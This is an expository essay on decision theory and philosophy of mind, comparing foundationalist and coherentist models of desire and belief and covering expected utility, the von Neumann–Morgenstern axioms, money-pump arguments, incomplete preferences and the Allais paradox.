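# Axioms and consequences as a model of human desire and reasoning, and its rivals

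## Two pictures of how wants and beliefs are organised

Philosophers have long disagreed about how a person's wants and beliefs fit together. On one old view, the axioms-plus-consequences picture, a person has a few basic wants and beliefs and derives all the others from them, as Euclid derived theorems from axioms. On the rival view, the coherentist picture, wants and beliefs support one another in a network, and none is wholly exempt from revision. More recently, economists, psychologists and neuroscientists have gathered evidence that bears on the dispute, from choices between gambles to brain recordings.

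### Means, ends and expected utility

*Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2007), an essay on how people plan, describes someone who wants chocolate. A supermarket a mile away sells it. The person needs a car to get there and keys to get into the car, so they pocket the keys. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate in the supermarket, so the person takes the keys back out and orders a chocolate pizza by phone. The person still wants chocolate but no longer has a reason to want the keys, the car or the trip to the supermarket.

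Chocolate is a terminal value here, something a person wants for its own sake. The keys and the drive have instrumental value, because the person wants them only for what they should lead to. The same thing can have both kinds of value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) uses the term "intrinsic desires" where Yudkowsky uses "terminal values". It gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well both for the child's own sake and because he would lose sleep otherwise. The entry also describes a way of deriving wants that does not involve means. Someone who wants to be civil may want not to shout at a drunk under the window, because holding back is itself part of being civil. So the "consequences" in the axioms-plus-consequences picture include instances of what a person basically wants, as well as means to it.

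Yudkowsky makes the distinction exact with an ideal decision system of four parts. In his example the decider's sister has pneumonia.

- Outcomes: the sister lives, or she dies.
- Actions: give her penicillin, or do not.
- A utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome: 1 if she lives, 0 if she dies.
- A conditional probability function, which gives the chance of each outcome under each action: she lives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she does not.

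The expected utility of an action is the sum, over all outcomes, of the outcome's utility times its probability given that action:

EU(action) = Σ U(outcome) × P(outcome | action)

Penicillin scores 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9, and no penicillin scores 1 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.7 = 0.3. The system picks the action with the highest score, so the sister gets her penicillin. If the decider came to believe that penicillin would leave her only a 0.1 chance of living, its score would drop to 0.1 and the system would withhold it, although the utility function had not changed. Terminal values are part of the utility function, while instrumental values depend on beliefs about what leads to what. This is why someone can drop an errand after hearing news on the radio and still like chocolate as much as before.

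The formalism also fixes a problem with the plain-English definition. Saving the sister would lose its appeal if it somehow caused a black hole to swallow the Earth, so even that want seems to depend on its consequences. In the formal system, an outcome is a complete course of events, including both the sister and the black hole, and the utility function scores the whole. But if actions lead straight to complete outcomes, with no steps in between, the system has no instrumental values. Yudkowsky restores them by adding the causal steps. If some state B reliably leads to C, however one arrives at B, then a planner who wants C can save a good deal of computation by aiming at B first. This shortcut is useful only while B still leads to C, which is why a person who needs to get into a car will not rip the door off with a steam shovel.

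Psychological hedonists hold that people have only one terminal value, pleasure, which would make the list of axioms very short. Yudkowsky's counterexample is a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck. She cannot have acted for the happiness she would feel afterwards. A hedonist may reply that she attached more importance to that choice than to the others, but this confuses the value of an outcome with the score of an action. A decision system chooses the action with the highest score whatever its goals are, so the reply doesn't show that she was seeking pleasure. Rejecting this bad argument for hedonism doesn't settle how many terminal values people have, and neither does the formalism, since a utility function can have one term or ten thousand.

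Yudkowsky also concedes that the human brain mixes terminal and instrumental values in a "mishmash of things-with-conditional-value". "We should ban guns" and "we should save lives" do not feel like different sorts of belief. Someone who wants to ban guns to cut crime may need a moment to see that cutting crime matters to them mainly because it saves lives, and an opponent may value freedom without knowing whether it is an end or a means. People probably do not store the history of how one value came from another. To find their terminal values, they have to pose themselves dilemmas ("would you do X if Y?"), which often mislead them. Given this concession, the axioms-plus-consequences picture holds only if there are terminal values to find underneath the mishmash.

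### Where reasons stop

The traditional argument that some things must be wanted for their own sake is a regress argument. Aristotle held that if people chose everything for the sake of something else, the process would go on to infinity and desire would be "empty and vain". Hume followed one chain to its end in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*. In his example, a man exercises to keep his health and wants health because sickness is painful, but can give no reason why he hates pain. At most, this shows that chains of wanting end somewhere, not that the end points are few or unchanging.

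Beliefs produce the same regress, and philosophers have worked out the possible answers for beliefs in more detail. Olsson (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, gives the example of Lucy, who believes that she will pass tomorrow's exam. Her reasons are other beliefs, about her earlier results and how well she has prepared, and those need reasons too. An earlier Stanford entry with the same title presents the sceptic's argument. A chain of reasons can go on for ever, stop, or return to where it started. The sceptic argues that an endless chain cannot justify anything, a stopping point is arbitrary, and a circle proves nothing, so no belief is justified.

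Foundationalists deny that every stopping point is arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* defines them as holding that some beliefs are justified without depending on any other belief, and that all other justified beliefs ultimately depend on these. Descartes wanted foundations that could not be false, but very little passes that test beyond "I exist" and a few similar beliefs, far too little to support everything else a person knows. Later foundationalists require less. A woman who believes that she has a headache does not seem to need a further premise to justify her belief, and many foundationalists count a belief as basic even if new evidence could overturn it.

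Most coherentists deny that justification passes from one belief to the next along a chain, so they are not defending circular argument. They hold that the whole system of beliefs is justified or not, and that a single belief is justified by fitting into it. The standard comparison is with witnesses in court, where several who agree can secure a verdict although none of them could alone. The philosopher C. I. Lewis defined a set of statements as coherent if each is more probable given all the others than without them. In Olsson's robbery example, "John was at the scene", "John owns a gun of the type the robber used" and "John banked a large sum the next day" form a coherent set, though none follows logically from the other two.

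But a well-made novel could pass this test. Coherence is a relation inside a system, so it is hard to see why it should be a guide to anything outside, and for any coherent system one can imagine another, equally coherent, that contradicts it. Most leading coherentists respond by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience, which takes them some way towards foundationalism. *Circular Reasoning*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, argues for coherentism but settles on a mixture of the two called foundherentism, in which some beliefs are more basic than others but none is beyond question. The essay guesses that this is now the most popular position. Foundherentism counts as a version of the coherentist picture by the definition given at the start, because nothing in it is wholly exempt from revision.

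All of these positions concern what entitles a person to a belief, not how a person's beliefs are actually organised. *Circular Reasoning* describes a philosophy student who took up presentism (roughly, the view that only the present exists) because it felt similar to other things he believed. If his adviser then gives him better reasons and he accepts them, his belief has a new justification, but its cause stays the same. Even a conclusive argument for foundationalism would therefore not settle whether anyone's beliefs rest on foundations psychologically.

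### Goetz's network

In *Ethics is not geometry*, the opening part of the LessWrong essay *Only humans can have human values*, Phil Goetz (2010) rejects the geometrical model for wants. In his view, preferences form a big network in which none is foundational and many conflict. Conflict makes it hard to act, so the network shifts until the conflicts are small. It can settle into many configurations, depending on the surroundings, and Goetz names a Catholic one, a Nazi one and that of the modern tolerant cosmopolitan. To a person inside any of them, the right answer to a moral question seems obvious, as though it followed from an underlying principle. Goetz thinks this is an illusion, and that the person is only judging one part of the network by the rest of it.

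He also argues that geometry doesn't support the people who appeal to it. A logic is a network of statements, and many different subsets of those statements could have served as its axioms. For example, someone who takes A and B as two axioms can derive the statement "A and B", while someone who takes "A and B" as a single axiom can derive A and B separately. Nothing in the set determines which statements are the axioms, and textbook writers choose them for convenience.

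This argument is weaker for wants than for theorems, because wants have a direction that the three statements lack. The decider wants penicillin to keep the sister alive, not the other way round. One can test for this direction by removing the supposed end and checking whether the want for the means goes too, then removing the means and checking whether the end is still wanted. The test gives a clear result for chocolate and car keys. It may not for freedom and low crime, and the real disagreement between Goetz and Yudkowsky is over values of that sort.

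Goetz gives an example, which he calls "allegedly true", that is harder to classify. A psychology class looked interested whenever their professor moved to the left of the room and bored whenever he moved to the right. By the end of the semester he was giving the whole lecture from the front left corner, and he was surprised when the students asked him why. He may have had a preference for attentive students, or only a bias towards the left, or a preference that became a bias if he kept lecturing from the left to a new class the next semester. Goetz says that there is no right answer. His evidence is mostly anecdote and broad history, and his suggestion that neurons work by reducing conflicts between preferences is a conjecture, though computer models of networks that work this way make it easier to test.

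Goetz sees one difference between networks of belief and networks of value. Beliefs refer to a world outside the network, so observation can favour one system over another. He doubts that ultimate values have any such outside check. Equally coherent rival systems are a problem for a coherentist about belief, but Goetz treats such rivalry between systems of value as an ordinary fact of history.

### Two senses of "axiom"

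Goetz uses "axiom of value" to mean a basic judgement of worth, such as "pleasure is better than pain". Decision theorists use "axiom" for conditions on the form of preferences. Transitivity, for example, requires a person who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water to prefer tea to water as well, but it does not require anyone to like tea. The Stanford Encyclopedia credits John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern with the result that makes these conditions important, which is that one can work out how strong each of a minimally rational person's preferences is from enough of their pairwise preferences. The utility function is derived from those preferences, whatever they are.

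The preference axioms do not settle what a decider wants. Suppose the utilities in the penicillin case are reversed, so that the decider gives 1 to the sister's death and 0 to her survival. Penicillin now scores 0.1 and no penicillin 0.7, so the decider lets her die without breaking any preference axiom. Conversely, a man whose only basic want is for money may rank three investments in a circle because he is bad at sums. Experiments in which people break transitivity therefore do not show that they lack basic wants, and perfect consistency, meaning agreement with the preference axioms, would not show that they have any. Some writers call such agreement "coherence", which can be confused with the coherentist picture, but preferences can obey every axiom without any of them supporting another.

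A preference axiom is most like a rule of inference in a mathematical proof. *Circular Reasoning* points out that a proof needs such rules as well as axioms, and that logicians can sometimes replace one with the other. Preference axioms and wants can't be exchanged in this way, because no rule about the form of preferences will yield a want.

### Three claims in one

Someone who says that people "have a utility function" may mean any of three things. The first is that we can assign numbers to outcomes so that expected utility predicts what people choose. The second is that the brain represents outcomes, weights them by their probabilities and compares the totals. The third is that a few of a person's values are terminal and the rest derive from them.

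An as-if model predicts choices without claiming that its quantities exist in the brain, while a process model describes the steps by which a person reaches a choice. Yudkowsky writes that human planners behave "as if" they distinguish means from ends, and says that his four-part system is not an efficient way to compute real decisions. If each possible plan counts as one action, the number of plans grows exponentially with their length, just as an alphabet of twenty-six letters allows about 10^141 texts of a hundred letters. A human planner rejects all the plans that begin with shooting oneself in the foot together, without scoring each one. The bare formula is therefore unworkable as a process model of ordinary planning, though the brain might use a procedure that needs less computation and comes close to the same answers.

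Philosophers of desire divide along a similar line. Functionalists think a desire is an inner state that plays a certain causal role. Interpretationists think it is a state of the whole creature, which the creature has because attributing the desire to it makes sense of its behaviour. If a creature's choices fit the model, an interpretationist has most of the grounds needed to say it has the desires the model describes, but a functionalist also needs evidence of inner states that play the right causal role.

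Any of these claims can be true while another is false. A nurse who gives penicillin for pneumonia out of habit makes the choice the formula predicts without calculating anything. A brain might do the full calculation over ten thousand unrelated terms, which would not support the view that people have a few basic wants. A person whose values all derive from two ends can still choose inconsistently through forgetfulness. Choice experiments can therefore test the claim about choices, but the claim about the brain needs evidence from the brain or from observing a decision as it happens. Neither kind of evidence alone can show how a person's values are arranged. That requires evidence about what happens to one value when the person gives up another, or stops believing that the one leads to the other.

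## What the preference axioms say and what follows from them

In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a proof that anyone who satisfies a short list of preference axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility. Modern versions of the theorem usually have four axioms about preferences between lotteries. A lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome, and a guaranteed outcome counts as a lottery with only one possible outcome. The axioms all use one relation, liking one lottery at least as much as another. Someone who likes X at least as much as Y, but not Y at least as much as X, strictly prefers X. Someone who likes each at least as much as the other is indifferent between them.

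### The four axioms

Completeness requires that, for every pair of lotteries, the person likes one at least as much as the other. Most people offered an apple or an orange either prefer one or are indifferent, and both attitudes satisfy the axiom. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which defends the axioms as requirements of rationality, describes someone who finds the two fruits too different to compare. That person neither prefers one nor is indifferent, so completeness fails. Everyday life rarely requires completeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* points out that a woman choosing one of five objects doesn't need to rank the other four if she knows which she likes best.

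Transitivity requires that a person who likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, also likes X at least as much as Z. Gustafsson gives the example of a coffee drinker with a sweet tooth who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can tell one from three. If taste is all she cares about, she is indifferent between one and two and between two and three, yet she prefers three to one, which violates transitivity. If she also wants to cut down on sugar whenever she can't taste the difference, her preferences form a cycle in which she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

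Continuity applies when a person prefers A to B and B to C. Some gamble that gives a high enough chance of A, and otherwise gives C, must then be better than B, and another with a low enough chance of A must be worse than B. For example, A could be two candy bars, B one candy bar and C sudden death. A person who would not accept even a tiny risk of death for a second candy bar violates the axiom. Crossing a busy road to buy the second bar means accepting such a risk.

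The last axiom, independence, requires a preference to stay the same when the same chance of some third thing is mixed into both options. A man who prefers the beach to the museum should also prefer "the beach if the car starts, otherwise home" to "the museum if the car starts, otherwise home". Gustafsson describes a person who prefers $1 million for certain to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, because she doesn't want to risk getting nothing. But she prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, since she now risks getting nothing either way. These choices sound sensible, but they violate independence. If she had only a two-in-three chance of receiving whichever of the first two options she chose, and got nothing otherwise, the certain million would become a two-in-three chance of $1 million, and the chance of $3 million would become 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.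 These are the options in the second choice, so her preference reverses when the same chance of nothing is added to both sides.

### From preferences to numbers

By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a person satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for all lotteries X and Y, the person likes X at least as much as Y exactly when

Σ P(outcome in X) × u(outcome) ≥ Σ P(outcome in Y) × u(outcome)

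This is a representation theorem because it shows that numbers can represent the preferences. One can find the numbers by asking about gambles. Suppose an engineer prefers job A to job B and job B to job C, and she can choose either B for certain or a gamble that gives her A if she wins and C if she loses. She takes the gamble when the chance of winning is close to one, and takes B when it is close to zero. The axioms ensure that she is indifferent at some chance in between.

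If this chance is 70% and we set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, then u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Her answer also determines some of her other preferences. Suppose she can sign with only one of two recruiters. The first can give her a 50% chance of job B and the second a 40% chance of job A, and she gets job C if the application fails. The first recruiter is worth 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 to her and the second 0.4 × 1 = 0.40, so she must prefer the second.

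The same conclusion follows without utilities. She regards B as equivalent to a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. By independence, a 50% chance of B is then equivalent to a 35% chance of A, with C otherwise in both cases. A 40% chance of A is better than a 35% chance, so if she signs with the first recruiter anyway, her preferences break an axiom.

The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. With u(A) = 100 and u(C) = 20, job B scores 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76. The recruiters now score 48 and 52, and the second still ranks higher. In general, one can multiply every utility by the same positive number and add any constant without changing how lotteries rank, because the probabilities in each lottery add up to 1. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same way, with different zero points and degree sizes. The ratios between differences stay the same. On both of the engineer's scales, the step from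 C to B is 7/3 times the step from B to A. But saying that she likes A twice as much as B is meaningless, and her numbers cannot be compared with anyone else's.

The number 0.7 describes which gambles she would take, so it reflects her caution as well as how much she likes job B. It does not mean that job B would give her 70% of the satisfaction of job A. If she had only ranked the three jobs, any number between 0 and 1 could have represented B.

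### Reading beliefs from preferences

Unlike the engineer's gambles, most real decisions don't come with stated odds. The philosopher Elliott Thornley explains in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that von Neumann and Morgenstern take probabilities as given, whereas the statistician Leonard Savage constructs a person's probabilities from their preferences. Frank Ramsey had earlier done something similar in his essay "Truth and Probability". According to Adrian Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Ramsey starts by assuming that people act in the way they think most likely to get them what they want.

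Ramsey's method needs an event that the person does not care about for its own sake. Suppose the engineer prefers job A to job C, but does not mind whether she gets "A if the event happens and C if not" or the reverse. She must then think the event as likely to happen as not, which gives a probability of one half without anyone having stated any odds. Gambles on that event can be used to measure her utilities, and the utilities can then be used to measure her other beliefs. If she is indifferent between job B and a gamble that gives her A if two companies merge and C if they don't, then

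P(merger) = (u(B) − u(C)) / (u(A) − u(C)) = 0.7

The result is unreliable if she owns shares in one of the companies, because she then cares about the merger itself as well as the job that depends on it.

In Savage's theory, a person chooses between acts whose results depend on the state of the world. If she would rather win a prize if it rains than if it snows, whatever the prize, then she counts rain as more probable. If her preferences satisfy his axioms, a single probability function fits all such comparisons. Ramsey and Savage thus extend the as-if model to belief. A person who satisfies their axioms acts as if she had exact probabilities, whether or not her brain contains them.

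### What the theorem leaves out

The preference axioms do not determine what a person wants, as the penicillin case with reversed utilities showed. Yudkowsky notes in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* that there are at least six consistent ways to rank pizza toppings. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that expected utility theory gives no standard for which preferences are acceptable.

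The theorem also does not identify which things people want for their own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a woman choosing between a batch of wood and a crate of bricks, whose preference may depend on whether she wants to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. A utility of 0.7 for the wood would not show which of these she wants to do. Assigning utilities to complete outcomes avoids part of this problem, but the number still does not show which parts of an outcome the person wants for their own sake. If two engineers both give job B a utility of 0.7, one may want it only for the salary, to support her mother, while the other loves building bridges. If the mother came into money, the first engineer might lose interest in the job, but the theorem cannot predict this because it represents preferences at one time.

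The theorem also yields only an as-if model, which leaves open how the person reaches a choice. Gustafsson wants preferences to be more than patterns of choice, so he takes a preference to be a disposition to form a real mental ranking of two options when comparing them. This makes completeness less demanding than it sounds, because a mind might be able to rank any two options without having stored every ranking, just as a pocket calculator can add any two numbers without having stored every sum. But a mind, like a calculator, could reach the same answers by many different procedures.

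Consistent attitudes also need not support one another. Risberg and Fogal (2025), in *Coherence and Incoherence*, criticise the widespread assumption that attitudes are coherent whenever they are not incoherent. On that assumption, a collection of unrelated attitudes would count as coherent as long as none of them clashed. A man who likes jazz, dislikes olives and wants to see Peru could satisfy every preference axiom, although none of these attitudes gives him a reason for the others.

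### The charge of emptiness

Whether someone has violated an axiom depends on how one describes the outcomes. Gustafsson discusses a traveller who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences seem circular. But the traveller may reply that staying at home would make him a coward if the alternative were mountaineering, but not if it were Rome. He would then be choosing among four outcomes instead of three, and his preferences would not be circular.

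If this reply is always available, no choice can ever violate transitivity. The coffee drinker can say that a cup with one lump is a different option when the alternative has two lumps than when it has three. Critics therefore call the theory empty, since it permits anything. Piper makes the related charge that Ramsey's axioms overlook how preferences depend on the way a person thinks of the options. She adds that the axioms presuppose the idea of maximising utility, which they are supposed to rescue from emptiness.

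Gustafsson replies by limiting how finely one may describe outcomes. Two outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires a person to be indifferent between them. The traveller may reasonably care about being a coward, but not about the mere fact that the other option was Rome. So "at home without being a coward" counts as one outcome, whatever the alternative was. If he prefers that outcome to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to that same outcome, his preferences are circular after all. The limit requires a prior view about what it is reasonable to care about, which no preference axiom can supply. Gustafsson accepts that this departs from purely formal decision theory.

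A psychologist can test the axioms without settling what is reasonable, by deciding before the experiment what will count as the same outcome. A violation may then show only that the description left out something the subjects cared about. Once the descriptions are fixed, the axioms rule out most imaginable patterns of choice, because these have circles in them and fit no utility function. In the discussion under John Wentworth's essay *Why Subagents?*, one reply compares preferences to an electric field. Moving an electron from one point to another takes the same energy by every route, and most imaginable fields likewise lack this property.

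### The money pump

The best-known argument for transitivity is that people who violate it can be exploited. The Stanford Encyclopedia traces the idea to Ramsey, who observed that a "cunning better" could make such a person lose no matter what happened. In Gustafsson's version, set in 1955, a university dean has three contracts. Contract A is for a full professorship at $5,000, B for an associate professorship at $5,500 and C for an assistant professorship at $6,000. A new recruit prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the better title costs him only a little pay. But he prefers C to A, because the difference in pay between them is large. He holds contract A, and the dean makes him three offers.

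1. For $20 he can swap A for C. He prefers C, so he pays.
2. For $20 he can swap C for B. He prefers B, so he pays.
3. For $20 he can swap B for A. He prefers A, so he pays.

He has the contract he started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the swaps. The argument assumes he will pay some small sum for each swap to a contract he prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that critics can reject this assumption, because preferences over contracts alone do not determine preferences over contracts combined with money.

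A recruit who knows which offers are coming can escape this version by reasoning backwards. He sees that once he holds B he will pay for A, so accepting the second offer would leave him with A and $40 poorer. He prefers to keep C, so he will refuse that offer. Accepting the first offer therefore leaves him with C, which he prefers to A even after paying $20. He stops after that swap and has not paid for anything he could have kept for free.

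Gustafsson therefore changes the offers. The dean first asks for $20 to go away and leave the recruit with A. If the recruit refuses, the dean will offer to swap A for B, and if he refuses again, to swap A for C. Both swaps are free, and the dean makes no more offers once the recruit accepts one. The recruit again reasons backwards. At the last offer he would take C. At the second he would therefore be choosing between B and C, and would take B. So at the first he is choosing between paying $20 to keep A and ending up with B. He prefers A to B by more than $20, so he pays for a contract that he could have kept by refusing every offer.

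The recruit might try to protect himself by resolving at the start to refuse every offer. Gustafsson objects that the recruit would then have to turn down C at the last offer, though he still prefers it to A, and that choosing against one's own preference is irrational. If the resolution changes what the recruit prefers, he escapes only by giving up his cyclic preferences, and the argument's conclusion is that he should give them up. He might also say that he hates being exploited, and would rather have B than pay for something he could have had free. Gustafsson replies that the recruit can foresee that he will not keep A for free, so he should treat its loss as a sunk cost.

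So far the argument covers only circles of strict preference. The coffee drinker who cares only about taste is indifferent at two of the three steps, so she has no reason to pay for those swaps. Gustafsson extends the argument to her case by offering her tickets whose prize depends on the colour of a card.

| | Red card | Green card | Blue card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket 1 | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
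| Ticket 2 | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |
| Ticket 3 | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |

If the card is red or green, she is indifferent between the cups she gets from tickets 1 and 2. If it is blue, ticket 1 gives her three lumps instead of one. Ticket 1 is better on one card and no worse on the others, so she should prefer it. For the same reason, she should prefer ticket 2 to ticket 3 and ticket 3 to ticket 1. Her strict preferences now form a circle, so the dean's method works on her too.

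A similar scheme exploits the person who broke independence. She holds a ticket with a two-in-three chance of leading to a coin toss for $3 million. She knows that if she reaches the toss, someone will offer her $1 million instead, and she will accept. Keeping the ticket therefore gives her a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which she likes less than the one-in-three chance of $3 million she would have if she refused the swap. So she pays now for a ticket without the swap, although she could have had the same gamble free by declining the million later. For continuity, Gustafsson finds only what he calls "almost a money-pump argument". Someone who will accept no risk of death for a second candy bar would pay a fixed price to remove a risk of death, however tiny. That may be odd, but the person does get a lower risk of death for the money.

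None of this is evidence that people satisfy the axioms. A man with circular preferences who never meets the dean loses nothing. Gustafsson accepts this but denies that it matters, because he thinks whether a person is rational should not depend on whom they happen to meet. He aims to show that circular preferences are irrational and does not claim that they are likely to do harm.

### Thornley's objection

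Some writers, especially in discussions of AI, go further and claim that mathematicians have proved that anyone who does not maximise expected utility must lose out. Yudkowsky refers to "a large family of coherence theorems" with this upshot. Thornley examined the theorems usually cited and found none that proves it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern and Savage theorems show which preferences a utility function can represent, but contain nothing about losses. Dutch book arguments show that people whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but the arguments place no limits on preferences. The complete class theorem connects avoiding bad strategies with maximising expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments concern losses, but they need further assumptions that may be false.

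One commenter on Thornley's essay answered with a small theorem. Let a function give the amount a person would pay to move from any situation to any other, with a negative amount if they would have to be paid. Suppose that no round trip costs them money overall, so they can't be money-pumped. Then if they would pay to go from the first situation to the second, and from the second to the third, they must demand payment to go from the third back to the first. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only cycles, and the representation theorem requires transitivity, which is a stronger condition. The commenter granted that the theorem assumes completeness, because the function gives a price for every pair. In the end they agreed about the mathematics but still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a mistake or had only left out an assumption in summarising.

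Thornley's main target is completeness. He suggests distinguishing indifference from having no preference at all, which he calls a preferential gap, by slightly improving one of the options. Someone indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But a person who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar, which would show that they weren't indifferent.

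Gaps like this allow a person to trade their way to a loss, but don't force them to. Someone who owns the egg might swap it for the album, and then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, without choosing against a preference at either step. Thornley proposes that they avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Having given up the egg, they would then refuse the egg minus a dollar. Thornley argues that someone who knows what offers are coming, reasons backwards and has transitive strict preferences can always follow this rule without acting against a preference, and that no money pump that targets incomplete preferences will work on them.

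Gustafsson has a longer series of offers which, he argues, makes even a cautious person with gaps in their preferences pay for something they could have kept. His argument relies on the principle that only the options still open should affect a choice. When the owner of the album is offered the egg minus a dollar, the original egg is gone, so Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in accepting. He also rejects a requirement to stick to an earlier plan whenever one has no preference against it. Thornley doesn't need that requirement. He needs only that people with gaps can follow the rule, and people plainly can remember what they have given up. Thornley's argument is the stronger one on whether they must lose money, because even if Gustafsson's principle is right and rationality alone would not oblige them to follow the rule, they still could.

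Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms depend on completeness. This is true of the full axioms, but Gustafsson does not use completeness to argue against circles of strict preference, or to argue for a weaker form of independence, under which mixing in a third option must not reverse a strict preference. So the recruit cannot defend his circle by saying that some of his other preferences are incomplete.

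### Several utility functions in one person

Some gaps in a person's preferences are only apparent. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes gaps that more information or thought would settle in just one way, gaps that could be settled in several ways, and gaps that nothing would settle. In the last case, a person may be unable to say whether the extinction of the giant panda would be worse than the destruction of the pyramids, however long they think about it.

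A single utility function can't represent a gap in a person's preferences, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. But a set of utility functions can represent one. The person likes X at least as much as Y exactly when every function in the set gives X at least as high an expected utility as Y. If some functions rank X higher and others rank Y higher, the person neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them.

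Suppose the engineer cares about both pay and time with her children, and cannot weigh one against the other. Job B is worth a 50% chance of job A judged by pay, and a 90% chance judged by time at home. If the chance of A is below 50%, B is better by both measures, and if it is above 90%, the gamble is better by both. In between she has no preference. A small rise in the salary for job B might move the first figure to 51% and leave the second at 90%, but she would still be undecided about a 70% chance. Her preferences do not yield a single number for B, and if she had to give one on a questionnaire, her answer would be partly made up. For the same reason, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend models in which a utility is a list of numbers or an interval.

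Gambles between things a person cannot compare raise a further puzzle. Someone tosses a coin to decide which of two closed boxes will hold the egg and which the album, then adds a dollar to the left box. The left box offers the same chances of egg and album as the right, plus a dollar, so it seems that one should take it. Yet however the coin landed, the person is choosing between one treasure with a dollar and the other without, and has no preference between those. Francis and Gustafsson argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that rationality requires taking the left box. Using the set of utility functions leads to the same conclusion, because the dollar gives the left box a higher expected utility on every function, even though the functions may rank the egg and the album differently.

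Wentworth interprets such a set as a committee that must agree unanimously before it changes anything. In his example, one member wants pepperoni on the pizza, the other wants mushrooms, and neither minds what else is on it. Both will accept a change from a plain pizza to one with either topping, and from one topping to both. But if the pizza has only pepperoni, the pepperoni member will veto a swap to mushrooms, and if it has only mushrooms, the mushroom member will veto a swap to pepperoni. From outside, the committee seems to prefer whichever topping it already has. Wentworth argues that such a committee can represent any preferences that contain no cycles, and that it needs only finitely many members if the number of options is finite.

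The veto prevents circles, but it can also block a gain. If the owner of the egg refuses to swap it for the album because one member objects, they will miss a later chance to swap the album for the egg plus a dollar. To avoid this, the committee would have to vote on whole plans instead of single trades. Majority voting would be less stable, because it can produce circles. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a shopper choosing among three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each containing a red, a blue and a green ball. The shopper prefers each box to one of the others because of a single more attractive ball, and so goes round in a circle. The entry compares this to Condorcet's paradox, in which majority votes among three options also form a circle.

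According to a later essay, *Why Not Subagents?*, the idea arose from asking what utility function the world's financial markets have. A market of traders who each maximise utility leaves no easy money for an outsider, but the market as a whole has no utility function, because its behaviour depends on how earlier trades distributed wealth. Wentworth thinks people resemble markets in this respect, since their choices often depend on how they arrived at a situation. He suggests that human behaviour approximates the choices of a committee of utility maximisers, and that this gives "a theoretical basis" for the popular idea that people contain competing inner agents.

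The mathematics doesn't support that much. One commenter objected that people who talk about inner agents mean something more substantial than incomplete preferences. Someone conceded in reply that behaving like a committee is different from containing one, but conjectured that evolution would produce committee-like behaviour mainly by building real committees, since those are easier to modify without creating circular preferences. They offered no evidence from brains. Another commenter noted that one can often divide the same preferences among members in several ways, so choices alone cannot identify the members. Wentworth also worked out the idea only for choices without uncertainty, and called the extension to gambles "a wide-open problem".

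In the network Goetz describes, conflicting preferences influence one another until the conflict shrinks. Even a real committee would not work this way. Wentworth's pepperoni and mushroom members never influence each other, so their preferences stay the same however many vetoes they cast.

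## How far human choices satisfy the axioms

It is hard to tell from choice experiments whether people have gaps in their preferences, because the experimenter usually makes them choose. A woman who can't compare two gambles still has to pick one, and her choice looks the same as that of someone who is indifferent or has a slight preference. The experimenter could, as Thornley suggests, add a dollar to one gamble and see whether that decides her choice. None of the experiments below did this, so they are little use for testing completeness. They test independence and transitivity much better.

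### Allais's two questions

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known challenge to independence in 1953. The table shows what each of four options pays, in millions of francs, in a draw with 100 numbered tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Allais asks people to choose between A and B, and then between C and D. Many choose A, which guarantees them a fortune, and then D, because a 10% chance looks much like an 11% chance and the prize is five times as large.

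No utility function fits this pair of answers. Preferring A to B requires

u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100) + 0.01 u(0)

and taking 0.89 u(100) from both sides leaves

0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0)

Preferring D to C requires

0.10 u(500) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(100) + 0.89 u(0)

and taking 0.89 u(0) from both sides leaves

0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(100)

This contradicts the earlier result, whatever numbers we put in. In the table, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so they give no reason to choose either way. On the other eleven tickets, C pays what A pays and D pays what B pays. Someone who chooses A should therefore choose C, and someone who chooses B should choose D.

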